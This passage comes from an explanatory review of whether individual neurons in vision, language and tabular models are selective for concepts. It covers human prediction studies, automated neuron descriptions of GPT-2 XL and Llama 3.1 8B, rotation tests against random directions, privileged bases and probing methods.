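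INVERT, a method that Bykov and colleagues published in 2023, ranks labels by AUC. The AUC has a standard significance test, which can rule out matches that are probably due to chance. But even a very weak preference can be significant in a large sample, so the share of neurons with a significant match is likely to be much higher than the share with a strong preference. For nearly half of the neurons, the AUC also did not drop when the concept was too narrow.

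### Surveys without labels

Another approach tests whether people can predict a neuron's behaviour, without asking them to name a concept. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 neurons in nine image models. To choose each neuron, they picked a layer at random and then a neuron at random from that layer. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images activated it more. About 30 people judged each neuron.

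Participants shown photographs as the examples chose correctly about 80% of the time in all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthetic examples were less helpful, which may partly explain Gale and colleagues' low figure.

People could average 80% accuracy by always being right about 60% of neurons and guessing on the rest, or by being moderately accurate on every neuron, so the average doesn't tell us what share of neurons people understand. Zimmermann and colleagues found considerable differences between neurons in the same model. Neurons that activated on fewer images were no easier to predict, so a neuron can respond rarely without responding to anything that people recognise.

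The task was also as easy as possible, because the two new images came from the extremes of the neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two models, using less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image activates the neuron more than 99% of images do. With synthetic examples, accuracy fell almost to chance. Participants could often recognise what activated a neuron most, but they could infer much less about the rest of its behaviour.

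In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which should reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could apparently use the weakly activating images to work out what the neuron did not respond to. The original scores of 83% and 80% therefore overstate how well people understood these neurons.

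Colin and colleagues argue that this correction reverses the ranking of the two models, since ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline. But ResNet-50 has less room to improve on its baseline. ResNet-50 scored 23 percentage points above its baseline out of a possible 40, and ViT-B/32 scored 26 above out of a possible 46. Both achieved about 57% of the possible improvement, so the corrected scores give little reason to prefer either model.

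### Do larger models have more interpretable neurons?

Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that larger models, which have more neurons, mix fewer concepts in each one. The models they tested ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and the training sets from about one million to 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret.

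Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors in deeper networks, with the most in ResNet and the fewest in AlexNet. They acknowledge that this measure tends to favour networks with more channels. When they widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 channels, the number of unique detectors rose. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few more, so the number of distinct concepts per channel fell. A larger network can therefore cover more concepts without a larger share of its neurons being selective.

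Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automatic measure based on how similar images look. The project's website, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the measure reproduces the human ranking of the models. According to Colin and colleagues, this work found that models differ mainly in how many highly uninterpretable neurons they have.

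Colin and colleagues also compared newer models, but they used features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four more recent general-purpose models of similar size. The study found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy, which is weak evidence because it included only six models, but the newer models were clearly no more interpretable.

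In a second task, participants described each feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, although it had the lowest score on the clicking task and their descriptions of its features agreed least with one another.

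## What share of neurons in language models can be described?

Researchers have labelled text for only a small part of what a language model might respond to, so the largest surveys have a second model describe each neuron in words. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Each of its 48 layers has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. Each MLP has 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200.

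### How GPT-4 described GPT-2 XL

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, summarise the method, which has four steps:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated a neuron most, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short explanation.
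3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some new excerpts, and have it simulate the neuron by predicting its activation on each token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For the main score, half of the new excerpts strongly activated the neuron and half were random. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give two reasons for this mix. Most neurons are rarely active, so random text alone contains few activations to predict. Also, a polysemantic neuron may have a simple explanation for its strongest activations even if it has none for everything it does. The score therefore mostly measures how well an explanation predicts strong activations.

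Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, based on the simulation's effect inside the network. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token predictions changed. They divided this by the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, and subtracted the result from 1. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0. This took too much computation to run on every neuron, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

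The average score was 0.151, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. For 5,203 neurons (1.7%), the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation, which requires a correlation of about 0.7. About 1,700 neurons (0.6%) scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's page on *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of these well-explained neurons "are not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

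Scores fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. One likely reason is that neurons near the input respond to particular words, while later ones depend more on context. Scores also fell sharply as the model under study got larger.

### What a low score can mean

A neuron may get a low score because it is polysemantic, or because it responds to one thing that people have no word for. But GPT-4 may also have missed a simple pattern, or written a good explanation and then failed to apply it when simulating the neuron. The 1.7% therefore does not estimate the share of neurons that are selective.

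A weak simulator can't be the whole reason for the neurons' low scores, because the simulator was able to produce high ones. Atkinson and Feucht report that when Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to explain, the explanations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Bills and colleagues optimised those directions for a high score, so this isn't a fair comparison of neurons and directions.

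OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. But the human explanations also scored poorly, as *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes, so having people write them would not have solved the problem.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a clearer prompt would help. The original prompt broke the text into a list of tokens and activations, which is hard to read. Their simplest alternative showed the ordinary text followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. On randomly chosen neurons, this raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 when GPT-4 did, which was not a statistically significant difference. (They used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout, so these scores are not directly comparable with the original 0.151.)

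They also rated explanations by hand, using neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, but with the new simulator, the average correlation for neurons from the same range was only 0.23. An explanation can apparently look very good beside a neuron's activations and still poorly predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. Some of the drop from above 0.35 to 0.23 probably comes from the weaker simulator, and some from choosing neurons by a noisy score and then remeasuring them.

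### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 explanations drawn at random from those that had scored at least 0.8, which should be the most reliable. They took each one literally, as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and nothing else.

They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence, to get inputs that should activate the neuron. To find inputs that should not activate it, they searched a large collection of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

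The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and the explanations fit 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usual terms for a detector.) The average F1 score was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the original explanations capture something, but they are often both too broad and too narrow. For example, a neuron explained as "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and fired on a sentence about revamping a website.

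This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing. A faint response to an unrelated word is as much an error as a strong one, although it may affect the network much less.

Still, Huang and colleagues show that a wrong explanation can easily get a perfect correlation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator will wrongly predict activity on "2001", but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the scoring excerpts. The five top excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.9999^5, or about 0.05%, so the score will almost never reveal the error.

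EleutherAI, a research group, gives a similar example of a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still score well if most of the excerpts that contain "stop" activate the unit.

Vague wording adds to the problem. More than 30% of explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It's unclear whether that includes pasta or cheese, so a simulator can interpret the phrase either way.

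### Do the described neurons affect behaviour?

Even a perfect explanation of when a neuron fires would not show what the network uses it for. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one input to another. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If some neurons represent the year, copying their activations from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the output from 2024 to 2001.

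They did this with groups of neurons for four concepts that together cover about 27% of the explanations: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and copied the activations of a growing share, from the top 1% to all of them. One ranking used GPT-4's explanations and scores, another was random, and the third used how closely each neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test inputs.

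Neurons selected using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random neurons on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The success of the third ranking suggests that the problem lies more in the explanations than in the neurons. Some neurons do track these concepts and affect the output, but the explanations are a poor way to find them. The correlation ranking had an advantage, though, since it used the test inputs themselves. The failure with single neurons also doesn't show that none of them is selective. If many neurons carry the same information, as in the network with the sentiment neuron, changing one leaves that information in the others.

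A more recent paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller groups of neurons that matter when Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" or "are" after "The parents". The researchers estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the choice, kept the most important ones and set the rest to their average activation. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 kept the model's preference for the correct verb almost fully intact. The model has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, so this is a tiny share. But the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, and the sentences followed a few simple templates, so longer or more varied text might involve many more neurons. Selecting neurons by their effect on the output did not require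 a description of any of them.

### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Many later studies have adopted or extended the method of Bills and colleagues, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues applied an improved version to all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for about $21,000.

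In this model, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. So Choi and colleagues described each neuron twice, once for each end of its range. The two descriptions are sometimes related. One neuron is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and strongly positive on text that mentions the east coast or the eastern Sierra.

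The main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A version of GPT-4o-mini, trained on descriptions that had scored well, wrote 25 candidates for each end of each neuron. A simulator then scored them on new text, using the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most and five random ones. For one neuron near the end of the network, four of five sample descriptions were about things like technical terms or capital letters and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth was about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. A researcher who made only one attempt could easily have concluded that this neuron had no simple description.

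Picking the best of 25 scores favours scores that are high by chance, but the effect was small. On 100 random neurons, scores on a further set of excerpts were 0.04 lower on average. Choi and colleagues also had a team member describe those 100 neurons, with access to the simulator and as many attempts as needed. They then scored both sets of descriptions with two simulators.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
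|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to simulate neurons | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, given instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions did slightly better with both simulators, but changing the simulator made a much larger difference than changing who wrote the description. For the same neurons and descriptions, the trained simulator's correlation of 0.61 accounts for 37% of the variation in activation, while the other simulator's 0.38 accounts for 14%. The trained simulator may be better at applying a description. But as Choi and colleagues point out, it may also have learned links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a human reader. In that case, 0.61 overstates how much a person could predict from the description.

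The pattern across layers differed from GPT-2 XL's. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the distribution of scores had two peaks. This suggests that these layers contain one group of neurons that are fairly easy to describe and another that are not, so a layer's average score doesn't represent either group well.

### What the two surveys can establish

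At least part of the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 must come from differences in method, so the rise does not show that Llama's neurons are four times as easy to describe as GPT-2 XL's. The surveys used different text, explainers, simulators and numbers of attempts, and Choi and colleagues got higher scores than the original 0.151 even with the original prompt format. GPT-2 XL's scores were therefore low partly because the original method failed to describe neurons that have a describable pattern.

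Both surveys examined every neuron, so their averages can't be the result of picking good examples. They show that many neurons have a short description that predicts some of their strongest activations, and that a smaller share have one that predicts them well. They can't show that a typical neuron responds to one concept, because they mostly test descriptions on the excerpts that activate a neuron most. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

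As in image models, a neuron's top examples show only a small part of its activity. The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that MLP neurons in a newer model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, are active above a threshold on 10–25% of tokens. The exact figure depends on the threshold, but 20 excerpts chosen from billions of tokens can hardly represent that much activity.

A description can also score fairly well without identifying one specific concept. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, objects that a single description of such a neuron tends to be a vague generalisation. A list of several patterns would be more accurate, but it would also raise scores, as combined labels do for image models. The share of neurons that researchers can describe is therefore likely to keep growing as explainers improve, whether or not the neurons are selective.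 These averages also can't show whether neurons are easier to describe than random directions without scores for random directions from the same procedure.

### A search for grandmother cells in medical records

Researchers who have a fixed list of labelled concepts can test a neuron on the whole dataset instead of only the examples that activate it most. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tested neurons this way in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model used records of visits to a hospital emergency department to predict four outcomes, such as whether the patient would die in hospital or need intensive care. The concepts were the diagnostic codes for each visit, from broad groups such as diseases of the circulatory system to specific conditions.

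They scored all 2,304 neurons (192 in each of 12 layers) with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a diagnosis is present. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and unlike the difference of means, it also detects a neuron that responds most to intermediate values. For each neuron and diagnosis, they found the share *p* of neurons with at least as much mutual information and calculated the surprisal, −ln *p*. A neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses. A neuron related to only one diagnosis would have a selectivity close to 1 for that diagnosis.

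Most neurons were neither strongly related to a diagnosis nor selective for one. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron related to congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. They also picked the best combination of surprisal and selectivity for each of the four outcomes, and only two of these combinations were statistically significant.

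A weakness of surprisal is that it depends only on rank. The top neuron for every diagnosis gets the maximum of ln 2,304, or 7.74, even if no neuron is related to that diagnosis and the top one ranked first by luck. One of the four best pairs had this maximum, but its selectivity was only 0.30 and its corrected p-value was 1.00.

A follow-up, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner's *ConceptTracer* (2026), fixed this by using mutual information directly. It also dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 examples and replaced the earlier significance test, which had assumed that scores were independent. The new test shuffles the patients' labels many times, keeping each patient's diagnoses together, and compares every real score with the highest scores from the shuffled data. This corrects for the number of neurons and diagnoses tested. In a newer version of TabPFN with 24 layers and 4,608 neurons, less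 than 1% of neurons were both significantly related to a diagnosis and significantly selective for it.

All four of the earlier best pairs involved congenital malformations or transport accidents, but none of the best pairs in the follow-up did. The earlier pairs may have depended on the old scoring or on rare diagnoses, though the follow-up changed the model as well as the method.

The figure of less than 1% could underestimate how many neurons have a real preference. The test is conservative, and one of the four datasets had only 352 visits, so the test would miss many moderate preferences. A neuron might also be selective for something other than a diagnosis, such as a combination of age and blood pressure. But a neuron can also pass the test with a weak preference. Selectivity also depends on how many concepts are on the list. A neuron equally related to every diagnosis on the list has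 a selectivity of 4% for each if the list is the 24 broadest diagnoses, and 0.3% if it is the 354 most specific.

The neurons studied in TabPFN also differ from those in the language-model surveys. Knauer and colleagues used the numbers that each layer passes to the next, while Bills and Choi and their colleagues used the neurons inside the MLP, which have a privileged basis. The low share in TabPFN may therefore be weak evidence about its MLP neurons.

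## Are neurons more selective than random directions?

Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for why so many channels in an image network match a concept. Concepts may be easy to find in a layer's activations, so that almost any direction would match one, not just a single neuron. Or training may align concepts with individual neurons, in which case most other directions would match few concepts.

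Bau and colleagues treated the first explanation as the default because of an earlier result. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they found the images that most strongly activated a neuron, then gave every neuron in the layer a random weight and found the images with the highest weighted sum of activations. Within each set, the images seemed to have something in common. Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye, and they acknowledged that top images do not explain how a neuron or direction behaves on other inputs.

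### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with Network Dissection's overlap score, which covers a whole labelled dataset. They applied it to the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, in three steps:

1. Fill a 256 × 256 matrix with random numbers from a bell curve and convert it into a random rotation *Q*, whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1.
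2. At every position in every image, replace the list of 256 activations *x* with *Qx*. Each new value is a random weighted combination of all the channels.
3. Score the 256 new values exactly as if they were channels, and count how many different concepts they match.

The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of *Q* recovers the original activations. A network that included this multiplication would classify every image exactly as before. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They retrained the later layers of an AlexNet from scratch and reached 51.7% accuracy with rotation and 51.9% without.

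The fully rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. If any direction were as selective as a neuron, it would have matched about as many concepts, though different ones. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

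Because the count is of distinct concepts, though, the share of directions that match some concept may have fallen by less than 80%.

### Why a rotation hides a concept

Suppose only channel 17 responds to lamps. The lamp direction then has a 1 in position 17 and zeros everywhere else. After the rotation, each new axis gives channel 17 a weight equal to the cosine of the angle between that axis and the lamp direction. The cosine is 1 if the two are perfectly aligned and 0 if they are perpendicular.

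The squares of channel 17's 256 new weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/√256, or about 0.06. The largest of 256 random weights, ignoring the sign, is usually about three times the typical size, so the best-aligned new axis has a cosine of about 0.19 with the lamp direction. If all the channels vary equally and independently, lamps account for 0.19², or about 4%, of the variation along that axis, and the other channels account for the rest.

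The test also detects partial alignment. If two channels carry the lamp signal equally, the lamp direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them before the rotation and about 0.19 with the best axis afterwards. If the lamp direction is random, the best cosine is about 0.19 both before and after. So if every concept in a layer had a random direction, rotation would not change the number of matched concepts on average. The large drop in AlexNet is therefore good evidence that many of its concepts line up at least partly with channels.

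Even so, some concepts can match an axis after a rotation. If a concept causes very large changes in activation, or if many channels respond to it, a small cosine may be enough for a random axis to match it.

### Top examples hide the difference

Zhou and colleagues' rotated layer included a head direction whose top images looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset that direction overlapped with heads less than the best single channel did. Someone who looked only at the top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, could easily have missed the difference.

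As with BERT's sentences, similar images have similar activations, so the top images along any direction can look consistent. Imagine 1,000 tight groups of similar photographs. A random direction puts the groups in a random order, but most of the top ten photographs will probably come from whichever group is first, so they will share a theme. Looking only at those ten would not reveal that the order of the other 999 groups is meaningless, but a score over the full range of activations would.

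Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions in BERT's final layer. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They did not know whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
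| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong. When annotators found one, it covered on average 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. But with so few sets, the results are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the patterns came from groups of similar sentences. For each direction, they measured how similar its top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole layer. The two similarities were closer for directions with a pattern than for those without, as this explanation predicts. A few unusual sentences also kept reappearing, with the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filling 48% of all top-ten places. The patterns remained when they removed these outliers, so the outliers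 were not the whole cause.

BERT's neurons could still differ from random directions over their full range of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested pairs of neurons and common words, and found that for about 2% of the pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track words. But they didn't run this test on random directions, so the result doesn't show whether neurons track words better than random directions do.

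Neurons did better than random directions when explanations were scored on how well they predicted activations, not just on whether the examples shared a visible theme. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, explanations of layer 10's neurons had an average score of 0.147, compared with 0.061 for random directions in the same layer. Both scores are low, and half of the test excerpts were top-activating examples, so the test did not represent the full range of activations.

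### Layers with and without a privileged basis

The results also conflict because the studies examined different kinds of layer. A nonlinear function acts separately on each of the GPT-2 XL neurons, which gives them a privileged basis. No such function acts on the output of BERT's final layer, so there is less reason to expect its neurons to be more selective than random directions. But this difference can't explain Szegedy and colleagues' result for AlexNet, because AlexNet's hidden layers use ReLU, which also acts on each neuron separately. A more likely reason is that Szegedy and colleagues relied on top images.

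The weights around a layer can compensate for a rotation of its representations only if no function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Consistent with this, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal) reports that arbitrary rotations of a neural network's representations cannot be inverted, unlike those of a linear network.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether neurons are special because of the nonlinear function. Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using nonlinear functions that acted along directions other than the neurons. One network had 24 neurons in the layer under study and a function that acted along 48 other directions. Bird then swept a cone, extending about 26 degrees from its centre, through the space of activations and recorded the share of activations inside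 it.

The activations showed little clustering before training. After training, they clustered around the directions along which the nonlinear function acted, or directly opposite them, rather than around the neurons. The layer had no nonlinear function immediately before it, so the function could not have pushed the activations there directly. Training must have adjusted the earlier weights to put them there. This is strong evidence that neurons are special because of the nonlinear function, at least in small networks. But Bird mostly measured where activations cluster, and a cluster around a neuron need not correspond to one concept.

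The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* argues that such functions strongly favour dedicating a neuron to each feature, provided the network has enough neurons. Training methods also matter. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each channel during training, greatly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet while accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

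Neurons can also differ from random directions in a layer where, in theory, they should not. The residual stream of a transformer is the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, and its coordinates should in theory be as arbitrary as those of word embeddings. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that these coordinates differ from random directions. According to Anthropic's summary, they ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes, and tentatively attributed the difference to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a model's weights.

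Adam scales the change to each weight separately. On its first step, it moves every weight by the same amount, however steep the loss is for that weight. If the slopes for two weights are 1 and 0.1, Adam moves both equally, in the direction (1, 1). If we describe the same two weights with axes turned by 45 degrees, the slopes become 0.64 and 0.78. Adam again moves equally along both axes, but in the original coordinates this is a step in the direction (1, 0). Plain gradient descent, which moves in proportion to the slopes, takes the same step either way. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* extends this to a whole training run: if you rotate the parameters, train, and then undo the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

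Dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, can have a similar effect. In a toy model from *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, features lined up with neurons when the dropout rate was above about 50%.

However, a privileged basis in the residual stream may involve only a few neurons. *content based privilege transformer residual streams* describes it as a few fixed coordinates with unusual statistics. Their unusual statistics do not imply that the other coordinates are selective for anything.

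### Would sparse random directions do as well?

Rotation changes the alignment between concepts and axes, but it also makes activations less sparse. After ReLU, a channel can be exactly zero at most positions and strongly active at a few. A rotated axis is a weighted sum of 256 channels, so it is almost never zero, and its values are distributed more like a bell curve. Part of the 80% drop may therefore come from the loss of sparsity.

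To separate the two, researchers need random directions that are active as rarely as neurons. They can subtract a constant from a random direction's activation and set anything below zero to zero, choosing the constant so that the result is zero on the same share of inputs as a neuron. The number of directions, the inputs and the scoring method should stay the same. Matching how much the activations vary would also help, since a direction that mostly weights nearly constant neurons is a poor baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, which is to draw random directions with the same pattern of variances and correlations as the activations.

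Even a control well matched to neurons on how often they are active could remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate, because selectivity can itself make a neuron rarely active. For example, a neuron that responds only to lamps will rarely be active if lamps are rare.

The forum post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023) reports a partial version of this control in Pythia-70M, using OpenAI's method of scoring explanations. Subtracting a constant from the activations along random directions and then applying ReLU did not noticeably improve the directions' scores. But the test could have hidden a real improvement, because the supposedly random excerpts had to contain some activation. Making a direction sparser therefore also made these excerpts more like the top-activating ones and harder to tell apart from them.

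The same post shows another way the scoring can mislead. In the residual stream, neurons scored well above random directions, but some directions there stay active through an entire excerpt, such as one full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values" can separate such excerpts from random ones without predicting which words within them produce the highest activation.

Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse activation makes some random directions easy to describe. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B but froze the encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature, at random values. They trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder, which rebuilds the layer's activations from the features. A language model described each feature from its top examples, then used the description to judge which of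 100 excerpts activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. About 30% of the features with random encoders scored above 0.7, while fully trained features averaged 0.90.

This makes a count of describable neurons hard to interpret without a similar count for sparse random directions. Korznikov and colleagues did not test neurons, though, so neurons may still be describable more often than such directions.

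They also report an average of 0.88 for features whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points, but this does not test random directions. Each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still gain a cosine of 0.6 with something perpendicular to that starting point. By chance, the best of the 73,728 random directions in this experiment would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept. Training could also change the encoder, so the features could still come to activate selectively.

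### A low bar

Neurons could beat matched random directions and still represent concepts poorly, because a random direction in a large layer is nearly perpendicular to almost any concept's direction. If *k* neurons share a concept equally, its direction has a cosine of 1/√*k* with each of them. In a layer of 256 neurons, the best of 256 random axes has a cosine of about 0.19 with the concept's direction, so the individual neurons beat the random axes when *k* is below about 28. When *k* is 20, each neuron has a cosine of 0.22 and beats the random axes, but accounts for only 5% of the squared length of the concept's direction.

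The test gets even easier to pass as layers get wider. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the best of 4,096 random axes has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the concept's direction, so a concept could be spread evenly over nearly 300 neurons and each of them would still align with it better than any of the random axes.

The OpenAI team searched for easily explained directions and found some that score much higher than most neurons. They began with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and adjusted the weights to bring the direction's activations closer to those the explanation predicted, then repeated the process with a new explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The gap of 0.57 between these optimised directions and neurons is much larger than the gap of about 0.09 between neurons and random directions.

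The search selected for directions that were easy to explain, so it shows that some such directions don't align with individual neurons, but not that they represent anything the model relies on. A fairer test fixes the concept in advance and compares a neuron with the best combination of neurons for that concept.

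## Does one neuron carry a concept as well as a combination of neurons?

Researchers usually test this by training probes on increasing numbers of neurons. A linear probe on a layer of *d* neurons multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept is present if the total exceeds a threshold. If only one weight can be nonzero, training the probe means finding the best single neuron. A sparse probe can use *k* neurons, and a full probe can use all *d*. Donnelly and Roegiest found that the sentiment neuron alone was less accurate than all the neurons together.

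A combination can detect a concept better than its best neuron by averaging out noise. If several neurons each detect dogs with an AUC of 0.76, their errors are independent and their activations follow bell curves, the sum of four has an AUC of 0.92 and the sum of sixteen has an AUC of 0.998. A combination can also cancel out an irrelevant signal. If one neuron responds to dogs and to snow, and another only to snow, subtracting the second from the first leaves a response only to dogs. The snow neuron is essential to this probe, although it carries no information about dogs by itself.

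### What makes the comparison fair

A single neuron is a special case of a combination, so the best combination always fits the training data at least as well as the best neuron. Researchers therefore have to choose neurons and weights on training data and score them on held-out data, where a probe that uses more neurons can do worse if it has fitted noise.

They also have to keep track of how many candidates each method searched. A layer of 1,024 neurons has about 524,000 pairs and 178 million sets of three. Held-out data corrects for this search only if nobody uses it to choose anything, including the layer or the type of probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use separate validation data to pick the best of several methods, then report only its test score. They note that trying probes on many SAEs and keeping whichever did best on the test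 data could make SAEs look better than they are.

A large probe may also learn the task by itself, without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task. For probes that predict parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising the tag for each word. They define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so the term here describes the probe, not a neuron.

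On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with its own hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones. The second probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

A probe on one neuron has only a weight and a threshold, far too few parameters to memorise thousands of words. A full probe can memorise many of them, so part of its advantage over the best neuron may come from memorisation rather than from how the network represents the concept.

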